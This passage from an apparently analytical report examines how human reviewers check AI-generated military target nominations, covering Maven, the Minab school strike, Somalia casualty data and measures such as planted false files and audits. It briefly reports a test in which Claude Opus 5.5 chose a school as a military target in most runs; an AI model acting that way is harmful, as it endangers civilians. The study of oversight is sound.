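The US military's position is that commanders always make the final call. The targeter's account is consistent with this, since he and the commander do different jobs. But if the staff below just clicked "accept", the commander may deliberate carefully over a nomination that nobody has checked. Manson argued in her conversation with Bateman that promising a human will decide is not enough. She wants the military to disclose how short decision times became, and whether people doubt the machine or themselves first.

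Other soldiers did question the software. Probasco found that operators in the 18th Airborne Corps switched off algorithms when they noticed accuracy dropping. In one case performance fell as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve the model. The human check worked as it should, which is good evidence that using Maven does not inevitably make people passive. But conditions were favourable. Company engineers worked beside the soldiers, and on an exercise range somebody knows where the targets are, so mistakes are found quickly. Staff who select targets inside Iran get far less feedback.

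### Whether speed leaves time for hard cases

Cukor's figures are the best argument that faster targeting need not weaken review. Suppose that a target takes 100 minutes, 97 to collect data and 3 to analyse it. If software cuts the collecting to 2 minutes, the analyst can handle 20 times as many targets in the same time and still spend 3 minutes analysing each. If the analyst doubles the analysis to 6 minutes, they can still handle about 12 times as many.

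This sum leaves out the problems that analysts sometimes notice while collecting data by hand, such as a date that does not fit or a source that two reports share. Some of the 97 minutes may therefore have served as a check, though probably a small and haphazard one.

Reviewers could also use the time saved on easy nominations for difficult ones. With ten reviewers and 1,000 nominations, spending 2 minutes on each of 900 easy cases leaves 54 minutes for each of the other 100. With 5,000 nominations, of which 4,500 are easy, the easy cases alone would take 9,000 minutes, and the whole staff has only 7,200. Sorting by difficulty therefore helps only while volume stays moderate. It also depends on recognising the hard cases, and a nomination based on an outdated file can look easy.

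Some of the reported gains plainly did not reduce the time for review. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence to cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, The Washington Institute reports. Only the transmission became faster, and aircrews gained time to think. A specialist in defence technology told the Financial Times that officers used to print target folders and wait hours or days for a superior's signature, but now wait minutes or seconds. Most of that wait was also idle time, although during a two-day wait someone may report that a family has moved into the building.

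Cooper's broader claim is that AI has cut processes lasting hours or days to seconds, but he does not say which processes. Reviewers lose nothing if these consist of matching coordinates to aircraft, but if they include deciding what a building is for, the software is making the judgment that human reviewers are there to make. CSIS says that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour or quality of judgment, but it supports this by describing what the program does, without measuring either. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven has performed in the Iran war, according to Newsmax.

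The most direct attempt to test the claim of greater care concerns Maven's early use in Somalia. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by The Intercept with Airwars, found no evidence that the software reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The rise in deaths is weak evidence that the software caused harm, because President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, just before Project Maven began, and the early models were so poor that analysts in Somalia soon stopped using them. The investigation is more useful as evidence against the claim that AI has already been shown to protect civilians.

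An army could show that speed had improved review by publishing how long reviewers spent on each nomination, and how many they rejected, before and after the software arrived. Maven should make these figures easy to collect, because every step runs through one program that could log it. No such figures appear to be public. Without them, the argument for speed remains reasonable in principle, but the pressures on commanders make it doubtful that much of the saved time went to the hard cases.

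### The comparison with Ukraine

American staff began to use Maven heavily in 2022, when a targeting cell in Europe started passing intelligence to Ukraine. Target volume was much lower than in Iran. The cell's busiest reported day had 267 potential targets, which would have given ten reviewers 27 minutes for each. The Americans called what they sent "points of interest" to avoid becoming direct participants in the war, and the Ukrainians decided what to attack.

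That arrangement put the Ukrainian army, which had its own sources and knew the ground better, between the nomination and the strike. It may have caught errors that an American commander reading an American file would have missed. How closely the Ukrainians checked is unknown. In one case they hit a mobile missile launcher 18 minutes after the Americans identified it, Manson told Democracy Now!, which may have left time for a second look. She told Bateman that the gap between finding a target and acting on it sometimes shrank to seconds, which is too short for such a check.

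Much of Ukraine's own volume now comes from drones. Manson expects Ukraine and Russia to produce about four million each in 2026. A pilot who steers a small drone by live video usually sees the target until shortly before impact and can turn away, so an army that adds these drones also adds people who look at the target. The crew of an aircraft that drops a bomb on coordinates from Maven may never see the target. The drones that Ukraine tested in September 2026, which finish the attack without a pilot, would resist jamming but remove part of the pilot's chance to see the target and turn away.

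## Investigations of strikes carried out with AI in the targeting process

Strike totals and review times show the conditions reviewers worked in, but not whether a particular check failed. Investigations of individual strikes come closer to showing this. The software may have made a mistake, reviewers may have missed a mistake, or the harm may have had another cause, and more than one of these can be true of the same strike.

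### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The local prosecutor gave the most detailed count of the dead in early April, a final toll of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Bloomberg puts the number of children at 123 or more. Iranian officials had earlier claimed between 168 and 180 deaths, and in March an Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that nobody outside the regime had confirmed those claims (Fox News, 2026, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*). The prosecutor's lower, itemised figure is more credible, though he is also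 an Iranian official.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. In March, Central Command appointed a general from outside the command to investigate, and officials involved told Bloomberg that the work had been nearly complete for months (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). In October, Bloomberg's sources said that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, The Straits Times). The findings known so far therefore come from anonymous officials through one news organisation, and the many articles repeating them are not independent confirmation.

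The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the US military's targeting data still classed the site as a Guard facility. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database used for targeting. The old classification remained in place for more than six years after that.

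Staff entered the site in Maven with the old classification, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. It is unclear whether software or staff moved it up the list. Preparing such lists had taken hours in past conflicts, but Maven cut much of the work to several minutes. The order for an overwhelming first assault also left less time to finalise targets. Washington set this deadline itself by choosing when to attack, whereas the enemy sets the deadline when a launcher is about to drive away.

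Investigators concluded that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven. Some expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter said the function has already caught some anomalies.

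If Maven had no such function in February, staff were relying on an alarm that did not exist. The software shows no warning when it has checked a file and found nothing wrong, and also when it has never checked the file. Treating the lack of a warning as clearance is an error of omission. Bainbridge's concern about who would notice if an alarm stopped working assumed that an alarm had been installed.

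Specialists in civilian harm might have noticed the school without help from Maven. They map a target's surroundings and look for signs of civilians. Such reviews were not compulsory, but they had become routine. Central Command's civilian-harm team did not review the Minab site, partly because the Pentagon had cut the team from ten people to one and partly because planners chose not to involve it. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts.

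### Whether analysts or software were to blame

Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign told the news site Semafor in March that people, rather than AI, were to blame for the deadly strike on a school in Iran (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). They said that analysts had failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite images, and had missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the targeting database. Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings.

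According to these sources, the compound was probably a deliberate target on a list the military had built over decades. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Reviewers who saw an anomaly commonly asked for computer vision to compare newer and older images, but nobody has established whether they did so in this case. Because a person has to become suspicious before the software is used, this procedure does little for a reviewer who has an outdated file and no reason to doubt it.

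Albergotti's sources thought that software might have caught the change. That is plausible if someone had run an automatic comparison on every building on the list, because new walls and a football pitch are visible from above. The Vals AI test described earlier gives some reason for doubt. According to an Albanian account, *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, the researchers gave the models satellite images of Minab from 2024 and 2025, one of which showed children in a playground. Claude Opus 5.5 therefore chose the school in most runs despite having recent pictures, although results differed considerably between companies' models. Finding military targets in a recent picture is a different task from comparing it with an old one, and nobody has published a test of Maven on these images. Still, the result is evidence against assuming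 that any capable model with a current picture would have recognised the school.

Other people suspected AI from the start. American forces had reportedly used Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the Pentagon was in a public dispute with Anthropic. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask how far the military had used AI in the Iran strikes. The investigators' later finding of over-reliance and the speed at which staff assembled the target lists support part of this suspicion. No public evidence supports the stronger claim that an algorithm mistook the school for a military building. The classification was years old and apparently correct when first recorded.

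The two accounts agree about where the error began but differ over whether software helped it go undetected. The investigators had access to the people involved, while Albergotti's sources were partly reconstructing what would normally have happened. The best reading is that the human check failed and that misplaced reliance on Maven was one of several reasons. The case resembles the outdated files in the earlier arithmetic, which reviewers cannot identify as outdated by studying them. Bloomberg reported that outdated imagery also contributed, so reviewers may have compared an old classification with an old picture and found that they matched.

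In September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. These legal conclusions do not depend on how blame is divided between people and software. Hindustan Times notes in *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* that the mission's report is not binding.

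The House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final Minab report within 30 days of completing it. But the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing in October, and it could postpone the deadline by taking longer to finish the report. CNN reported that the military had also delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

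### A vehicle near Barisha

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, were driving a 35-year-old farm labourer named Barakat home from work at an olive press. Most American surveillance was trained on the compound. Shabibi reports that Maven's software detected the vehicle, which people had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed both friends, and Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

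The software seems to have been right that there was a vehicle. The commander then had to judge whether the people inside threatened the raid. A threat was plausible, since a vehicle moving near a raid at night could be carrying reinforcements. But there is no public account of what the commander saw, how long the decision took, or whether anyone looked at the occupants before the helicopters attacked.

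The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. The military has not shown any evidence that the men were fighters. If they were the labourers Barakat describes, the human check failed at the step of judging whether the vehicle was an enemy's.

Maven still contributed to the outcome, because without the detection the commander might not have known about the vehicle. When software finds an object that people would have overlooked, it can prevent an error of omission, but someone may then wrongly decide to attack that object. The detection's influence on the commander depends partly on how it appeared on the screen. An alert in the middle of a raid suggests danger, while a plain box labelled "vehicle" leaves the judgment open. Manson's book first made Maven's role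 public in 2026, seven years after the attack, and the display has not been described.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Single cases cannot show whether software makes mistakes more or less common. On 18 November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published Shabibi's comparison of American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures from The Intercept's article.

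| Airwars data on alleged US strikes | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the earlier period. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths came from the higher rate per strike.

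Even the increase in the rate is uncertain. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With so few harmful strikes, a gap this large would appear by chance roughly a quarter of the time if the underlying risk had not changed.

The looser strike rules of March 2017 also complicate the comparison. According to The Intercept (2020), the reported designation of parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities" removed an Obama-era rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Dropping that rule would probably increase both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, with or without software. The looser rules covered about nine months of the earlier period and all of the later one. Comparing those nine months with the months after December would hold the policy constant, but nine months might include too few strikes to support a conclusion.

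*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the Airwars version of the article, reports that Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan. It is also not public how many of the 153 strikes used Maven, and the software cannot have caused deaths in the others. The number could be small, because analysts there soon stopped using the early models.

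The counts depend on how much evidence researchers require. The two minimums in the table add up to 104 deaths in four years, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 deaths for the whole period since 2007, based on incidents with fair local reporting or American confirmation. The newer comparison must be based on different rules, which perhaps allow less certain reports. US forces have confirmed five civilian deaths. These differences affect the totals more than the trend, unless reporting from Somalia improved between the two periods, in which case better counting would explain some of the rise.

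For the same reasons, the data do not support the claim that Maven protected civilians. If it had, one would hope to see fewer deaths per strike, but the recorded rate rose. The effect of the looser rules could be hiding either a benefit or a harm from Maven. The Intercept calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from a large enough sample, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

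### What the records leave out

It is unclear whether the Pentagon knows which of its strikes used AI. In February 2024 an American airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior American official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting. The military admitted later that year that the strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians, and in 2025 it confirmed one death and sent condolences to al-Rawi's family, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. Airwars (2026), which investigated with The Independent, believes this may be the first time the United States has accepted killing a civilian in an AI-assisted strike. A spokesperson responded that the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific strikes.

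That seems inconsistent with a system that runs nearly every step of targeting through one program. The software may not keep such a record, or staff may be unable to match its logs to individual strikes. Either problem would prevent the simplest useful comparison, between strikes with and without AI in the same months under the same rules. Even with such records, the comparison would have to account for the type of target, because commanders might use the software mainly for difficult ones.

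The table lists what an investigator would need in order to judge the human check.

| Record | What it would show | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Which strikes used AI, and for what | Whether harm differs when software is involved | Occasional statements about individual strikes |
| Approval logs | Who approved a nomination and which evidence they opened | Nothing systematic |
| Time per review | Whether checks became shorter as volume or trust grew | Anecdotes |
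| Rejected nominations, with reasons | How often reviewers say no, and whether they are right | Nothing systematic |
| Verified civilian harm | Which approvals were wrong | Partial and disputed counts |

Calculating the catch rate requires both of the last two records. The findings on Minab are limited in the same way as the inquiries into the Patriot shootdowns, because they do not show how many other schools, if any, reviewers removed from the first day's list.

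Investigations also start from harm that someone has noticed. In May 2026 Admiral Cooper said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. He knew of one active civilian-casualty investigation arising from the use of 13,629 munitions, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran. Some of these reports may be unfounded or describe Israeli strikes, but one investigation cannot show which.

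### The inspector general's review of civilian protection

The Pentagon had started to build part of this record. After the Kabul drone strike in 2021, it drew up a plan to prevent and respond to civilian harm, with 133 actions under 11 objectives. The department's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), evaluated the plan in a report of 13 May 2026. By February 2025, the report found, the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four, but it had fully implemented none by the deadline at the end of September 2025.

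Some of the delay came before the cuts. Fifteen parts of the department reported difficulty hiring qualified people, and the steering committee took until December 2024 to decide which offices were responsible for which actions. In February 2025, the acting under secretary for policy and the Army secretary separately proposed major changes. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but commands had already lost or reassigned many of their specialists, and the steering committee had stopped meeting. The department also ended funding for a data platform that would have stored information on civilian harm (the last row of the table) and was on track for first use on 1 October 2025.

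The inspector general warned that the department may not comply with a policy on civilian casualties that federal law requires. The under secretary for policy partly agreed but said a plan to ensure compliance was unnecessary, so that recommendation remains unresolved. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told a congressional hearing that reorganisation had caused some of the disruption and that the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian harm, according to *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (Military Times, 2026). The former chief of harm assessments at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence called the inspector general's report a "whitewash" that understated the damage, according to The Intercept (2026). He was among those the Pentagon forced out, so he is hardly neutral, but the inspector general's findings are serious even without his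 criticism.

The evaluation covered the programme as a whole and did not examine Minab or targeting software. It is relevant to the human check because these specialists gave a second review before a strike and feedback after it. The Center had about 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of that year, according to The Intercept. That is a cut of more than three quarters, but the Pentagon's annual report (Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, 2026) describes a reduction of about two thirds. Defense officials said that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. In August, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reported that the backlash might lead to a partial restoration.

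The Center has developed an AI assistant that helps military staff analyse the civilian environment during operations. In an Army exercise, it reportedly cut the time needed to produce a civilian assessment by 97%. There is no published figure for how many schools, clinics or occupied houses it missed.

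## Measures to keep reviewers checking, and how they have performed

Better records would show how often reviewers miss a wrong target, but they would not make reviewers check more carefully. Psychologists, engineers and regulators have tried many ways to get people to do so. Nearly all the trials were in hospitals, flight simulators and airport security, so they are better evidence of which measures can work than of how much those measures would help in a targeting cell.

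### Changing what reviewers see and when

Reviewers normally see the machine's answer before the evidence, but software could reverse that order. For example, it could show an analyst a picture of a shed without the label "weapons store", and have the analyst record what the building seems to be before showing the label.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether or not the AI was right. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Answering first did not make them better at telling the AI's good advice from its bad. An army that adopted this method should expect its reviewers to reject more correct nominations as well as more wrong ones. The method also requires evidence that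 a person can read unaided, which rules out nominations built from thousands of phone records.

"Cognitive forcing" measures interrupt quick acceptance of a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested them with 199 people, some of whom got AI suggestions for making meals lower in carbohydrates. Some participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These three groups followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the AI's answer and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. Busy staff would have good reason to work around such designs.

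A stronger version blocks the action. Strom and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to an ordering system with or without a near-total block on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that makes it dangerous. Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of alerts in the group with the block, compared with 14% in the other group. The researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed. In targeting, the equivalent would be an approval button that stays locked until someone attaches an image from the past week. The delay would be a minor problem for a building but a serious one for a launcher about to drive away. The lock is also one of the few interface measures that could catch an outdated file, because it makes the reviewer obtain new information.

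Required paperwork has a weaker record. When hospitals in Ontario had to adopt a surgical safety checklist, Urbach and colleagues (2014) found that the death rate within 30 days of surgery went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could be due to chance, although the hospitals reported very high compliance. A written reason for each approval could become a similar formality, especially now that a language model can draft it, but it may still help if somebody reads it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students on a simulated flight task showed less automation bias when the experimenters held them accountable for accuracy or overall performance. Officers who expect questions only about refusals have an incentive to approve without checking, so they would have to answer for approvals too.

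### Showing uncertainty and giving explanations

A reviewer who knows only that a system is right 95% of the time cannot tell which nominations to doubt. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 simulated approaches with an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the others saw its confidence in each diagnosis, updated as conditions changed. The second group had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and more often reversed a response that was not working.

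Reviewers can read a confidence figure in a second or two, so showing one suits high volumes and helps them spend their time on the doubtful cases. But the figures have to be accurate, and a detector trained on dusty ground may assign high confidence to wrong identifications in a jungle. The score also covers only recognition, not how people are using a building.

Explanations are more popular with designers but have performed less well. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. According to Romeo and Conti, explanations that are too technical or too simple can create this risk, particularly among less experienced staff who know little about AI.

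Explanations help reviewers mainly when they make the AI's answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments with 731 people, mostly using mazes that an AI had solved, and found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they lowered the effort of verifying the answer, as a highlighted route through a hard maze does. For a shed nominated as a target, the equivalent is a set of links to the three most important pieces of evidence, each with its date and original source. A fluent paragraph arguing for the strike would probably do harm.

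### Planting false nominations

Airport screeners face an extreme form of the prevalence problem, because nearly every bag is harmless. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. After the screener decides whether to stop the bag, a message on the screen explains that the image was a test. Supervisors can then measure how often screeners catch the inserted threats, and screeners get feedback that they almost never get from ordinary bags.

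Meuter and Lacherez (2016) used four months of these records to study how pace affects screeners. Detection was worse in longer shifts with many bags per minute, and in busy shifts the decline began within the first ten minutes. This is the best field evidence that volume lowers the catch rate in security work, but the study was observational, so other differences between busy and quiet shifts may have contributed.

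Planted errors can also work as training. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) showed that short bursts of practice with common targets and full feedback helped people keep detecting targets afterwards, when targets were rare and there was no feedback. Targeting reviewers could train the same way by starting each shift with ten minutes of practice files, many of them wrong, without putting false files in the live queue.

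Only files in the live queue measure how reviewers actually work. The number needed depends on the precision wanted. To estimate a catch rate *p* to within a margin *d* at 95% confidence takes roughly

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

planted files. For a catch rate of 50% and a margin of 10 points, that is 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 96. A margin of 5 points takes four times as many, about 384.

Suppose one file in 50 is false. A unit that handles 300 files a day would take 16 days to reach 96 false ones. A unit that handles 5,000 a day would take one day, so the test gets easier as volume grows. Estimating each of ten reviewers separately would take the smaller unit 160 days. If the unit reused a few templates, the result would be less precise than the formula implies, because 96 copies of one mistake are closer to a single test than to 96.

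The estimate would also cover only the mistakes that testers had planted. American airport screeners had worked for years with test images projected into their X-rays when ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past them in 67 of 70 attempts. Those attempts tested the whole checkpoint, including searches of people, which projected images cannot test. A targeting unit would need to plant some files that contradict the image and others whose only fault is that they are out of date.

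### The danger of striking a planted target

A screener who misses a projected knife harms nobody because the knife isn't real, but a reviewer who approves a planted false nomination orders an attack on a real place. If reviewers catch half of the 96 planted files, they approve the other 48, and some mechanism has to withdraw every one of them. If that mechanism failed once in 1,000 times and a new round ran every 16 days, the army would approve about 1,100 false targets a year and strike roughly one.

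That may still be fewer deaths than the tests prevent. At 300 files a day, the same unit reviews about 107,000 genuine nominations a year. If 1% of them are wrong, each percentage point the tests add to the reviewers' catch rate stops about 11 wrong approvals a year. But few commanders would want to tell a family that the army had invented the file on their house, and they would be right to demand a safer design.

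One way to test reviewers safely with false nominations would be to keep coordinates out of the file. A separate server would release them to the weapon only after approval, and it would hold none for a false nomination, so approving one would not lead to a strike. Testers could also use old images of buildings that earlier strikes had destroyed. They should not use fleeting targets in tests, since a false launcher takes attention away from a real one. Reviewers need to know that tests exist, but someone who suspects that a strange file is only a test may approve it carelessly when it is real, so a missed test has to have consequences for the reviewer.

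### Manual work, rotation and second reviewers

Bainbridge wanted operators to run the process by hand for part of each shift. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested a version of this idea in three 30-minute flight simulation sessions. All groups detected few of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. Some participants then monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes before the automation took over again, and afterwards they detected significantly more of its failures than people who had kept the automation throughout. The manual period worked equally well whether everyone took one or only those whose monitoring had been poor.

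Targeting software could hide its boxes for part of a shift, such as ten minutes in every 90 (11% of working time), and let analysts search the imagery unaided. This would maintain their skill at reading raw imagery and sometimes reveal objects, such as bicycles, that the detector had not marked. Alternatively, the software could nominate a target in some cases and only lay out the evidence in others. Neither approach makes the software less accurate, so Bainbridge's objection to artificial failures does not apply. A force in a hurry would find either approach hard to defend, however, because it would be deliberately leaving unused some of the capability it had bought.

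Rotating reviewers off the task is easier to arrange. European aviation rules normally limit a baggage screener to 20 minutes of continuous viewing, followed by at least 10 minutes away from the images. It is less certain that trained experts need such breaks. In a trial covering nearly 1.2 million women in England, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) had the second of two mammogram readers go through some batches in the opposite order, so that the two would not be tired during the same cases. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women with the change and 0.87% without it. Fatigue within a session may matter little for specialists who control their own pace, but reviewers facing a queue that someone else fills are more like the airport screeners.

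Adding a second reviewer can make both people check less. Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews in a simulated cockpit were as likely as individuals to miss problems the automation had not flagged, and as likely to follow its wrong directions. Cymek and colleagues (2023) had 42 people look for defects in circuit boards, half of them after a robot had supposedly inspected the same boards. Those working alone found 4.2 defects on average, and those following the robot found 3.3. Both groups searched nearly the whole surface of the boards, so people may look everywhere and still notice less when they believe someone has already looked.

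The second reviewer should therefore not know what the first one decided, or that there was an earlier decision. In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and a reviewer catches 20% of the errors and refuses 5% of the correct nominations. If a second reviewer works independently and either can stop a strike, the two together catch 3.6 errors on average instead of 2, and refuse about 97 correct nominations instead of 50. A better rule would send disagreements to a third person with access to new evidence.

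If investigators follow up every rejected file, separate reviews also let them estimate how many errors both reviewers missed, using the method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimated total is the number of errors the first reviewer caught multiplied by the number the second caught, divided by the number both caught. If each catches 60 wrong nominations and 36 are the same, the estimated total is about 100. Together they caught 84, so about 16 got past both.

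This method underestimates the total number of errors when neither reviewer can detect some of them. Suppose that 40 of 100 errors come from outdated files and are undetectable to both reviewers, and that each reviewer catches 54 of the other 60, with about 49 caught by both. The formula gives a total of about 60 errors, so each reviewer appears to catch 90% of errors when the true figure is 54%. The method would still show which reviewers are careless, but a second person would have to review every file in the sample.

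### Training on the machine's failures

People seem to check a system's advice more when they have seen it fail than when they have only been told it can. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some of them saw the aid fail, while others only heard that it might. Those who had seen failures later checked more of the information needed to verify the aid's advice, but still not all of it.

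The benefit may be narrow. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) trained 45 people for three and a half hours on automation that was fully reliable, misdiagnosed faults or missed them, and tested them a week later. Those trained on automation that missed faults were very prone to follow it when it gave a wrong diagnosis instead. Differences in trust from the training disappeared during the test. In the study of cockpit crews, warnings about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission.

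An analyst who has learned to expect trees labelled as people may be unprepared for a school labelled as a barracks. Training would have to include several kinds of error and be repeated, perhaps every few weeks. Training doesn't lengthen the review of each nomination, which makes it attractive to armies with long queues, but it also can't give a reviewer who has 86 seconds the time to use what they learned.

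### Limits on workload, audits and feedback

American law already limits how fast technicians may check cervical smear tests. Congress tightened the rules after newspapers reported in 1987 that some laboratories were rushing the work. A technician may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over at least eight hours, which works out to just under five minutes per slide. A second person must re-examine at least 10% of the cases the technician reads as normal, much like auditing a reviewer's approvals. If a patient later has a serious abnormality, the laboratory must recheck her normal slides from the previous five years.

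No randomised trial has measured how many cancers these rules help catch, but they show that a country can enforce a cap on a tedious visual check where mistakes can be fatal. The same cap on target nominations would require three reviewers for 300 nominations a day and 50 for 5,000. A commander could respond by hiring reviewers, sending fewer nominations, or letting software discard the excess before anyone counts it. The pressure for speed in American operations makes the last response a real risk.

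A minimum review time is easier to impose but also easier to evade, because a reviewer can wait two minutes without reading the file. Software could instead respond to how reviewers behave. Kahn and colleagues (2024) describe a civilian attempt at this. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent alerts and to suspend automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers got no training, only a written summary that they could easily ignore. It was unclear whether the changes worked, and the US road-safety regulator opened a new investigation four months later. A targeting program that suspended reviewers for approving too fast would need better evidence that suspensions work, and a commander willing to lose a reviewer during a war.

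Audits estimate how many wrong approvals get past reviewers. A separate team picks approved nominations at random and rebuilds each case from the raw evidence, without knowing the first reviewer's reasoning. If 300 audited files contain no errors, the true share of wrong approvals is probably below 1%, by a standard rule that divides three by the sample size. The same sample size works for a queue of 10,000 or a million, so ten audits a day would give a monthly estimate however many targets the software produced. If the team can't find new evidence, it will repeat the first reviewer's mistakes.

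Auditors then have to tell reviewers what they found. Ivers and colleagues (2012) combined trials of audit and feedback for health professionals and found a median gain of 4.3 percentage points in following the desired practice. The effects were larger when performance had been poor and when a supervisor or colleague gave the feedback more than once. A gain of that size would help, but it would raise a 20% catch rate only to about 24%. Strike assessments could provide similar feedback if they recorded what a building had contained and were sent to the person who approved the strike.

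### What the measures would cost at high volume

The table applies some of these measures to the ten reviewers from the earlier example, who have a combined 7,200 minutes a day. The times are guesses, except for the period of manual work, which is based on the 1996 experiment.

| Measure | Assumed time | 300 nominations a day | 1,000 a day | 5,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer judges first | 1 minute per nomination | 4% of staff time | 14% | 69% |
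| Written reason | 30 seconds per nomination | 2% | 7% | 35% |
| Planted false files | 1 file in 50 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Random audits | 10 a day, 1 hour each | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Manual work | 10 minutes in every 90 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Independent second reviewer | Every file twice | 50% | 50% | 50% |

As the number of nominations rises, measures that add a step to each one are the first to become impractical. Planted test files and audits can be used at any volume, but they mostly show when checking is poor and do little to improve it. At 5,000 nominations a day, a commander would probably learn from them that reviewers with 86 seconds per file catch very little, and the remedy would be more reviewers or fewer nominations.

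### What armed forces are known to do

Public accounts show armed forces using some of the easier measures, such as the US Army's revised Patriot training, West Point's teaching about AI and Maven's new search for inconsistent intelligence. Israel used a sample of Lavender's nominations to test the software, not the people checking it.

Armed forces have cut back measures that took more time or staff, as Israel reportedly did with its corroboration rule for Lavender and the Pentagon with its civilian-harm specialists. No armed force appears to have said publicly that it plants false nominations to test reviewers, hides the machine's answer until the reviewer has made a judgment, or caps the number of nominations per reviewer. Some may do so in secret, though an army whose reviewers caught a high share of false nominations would have reason to publicise it.

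### What governments have promised

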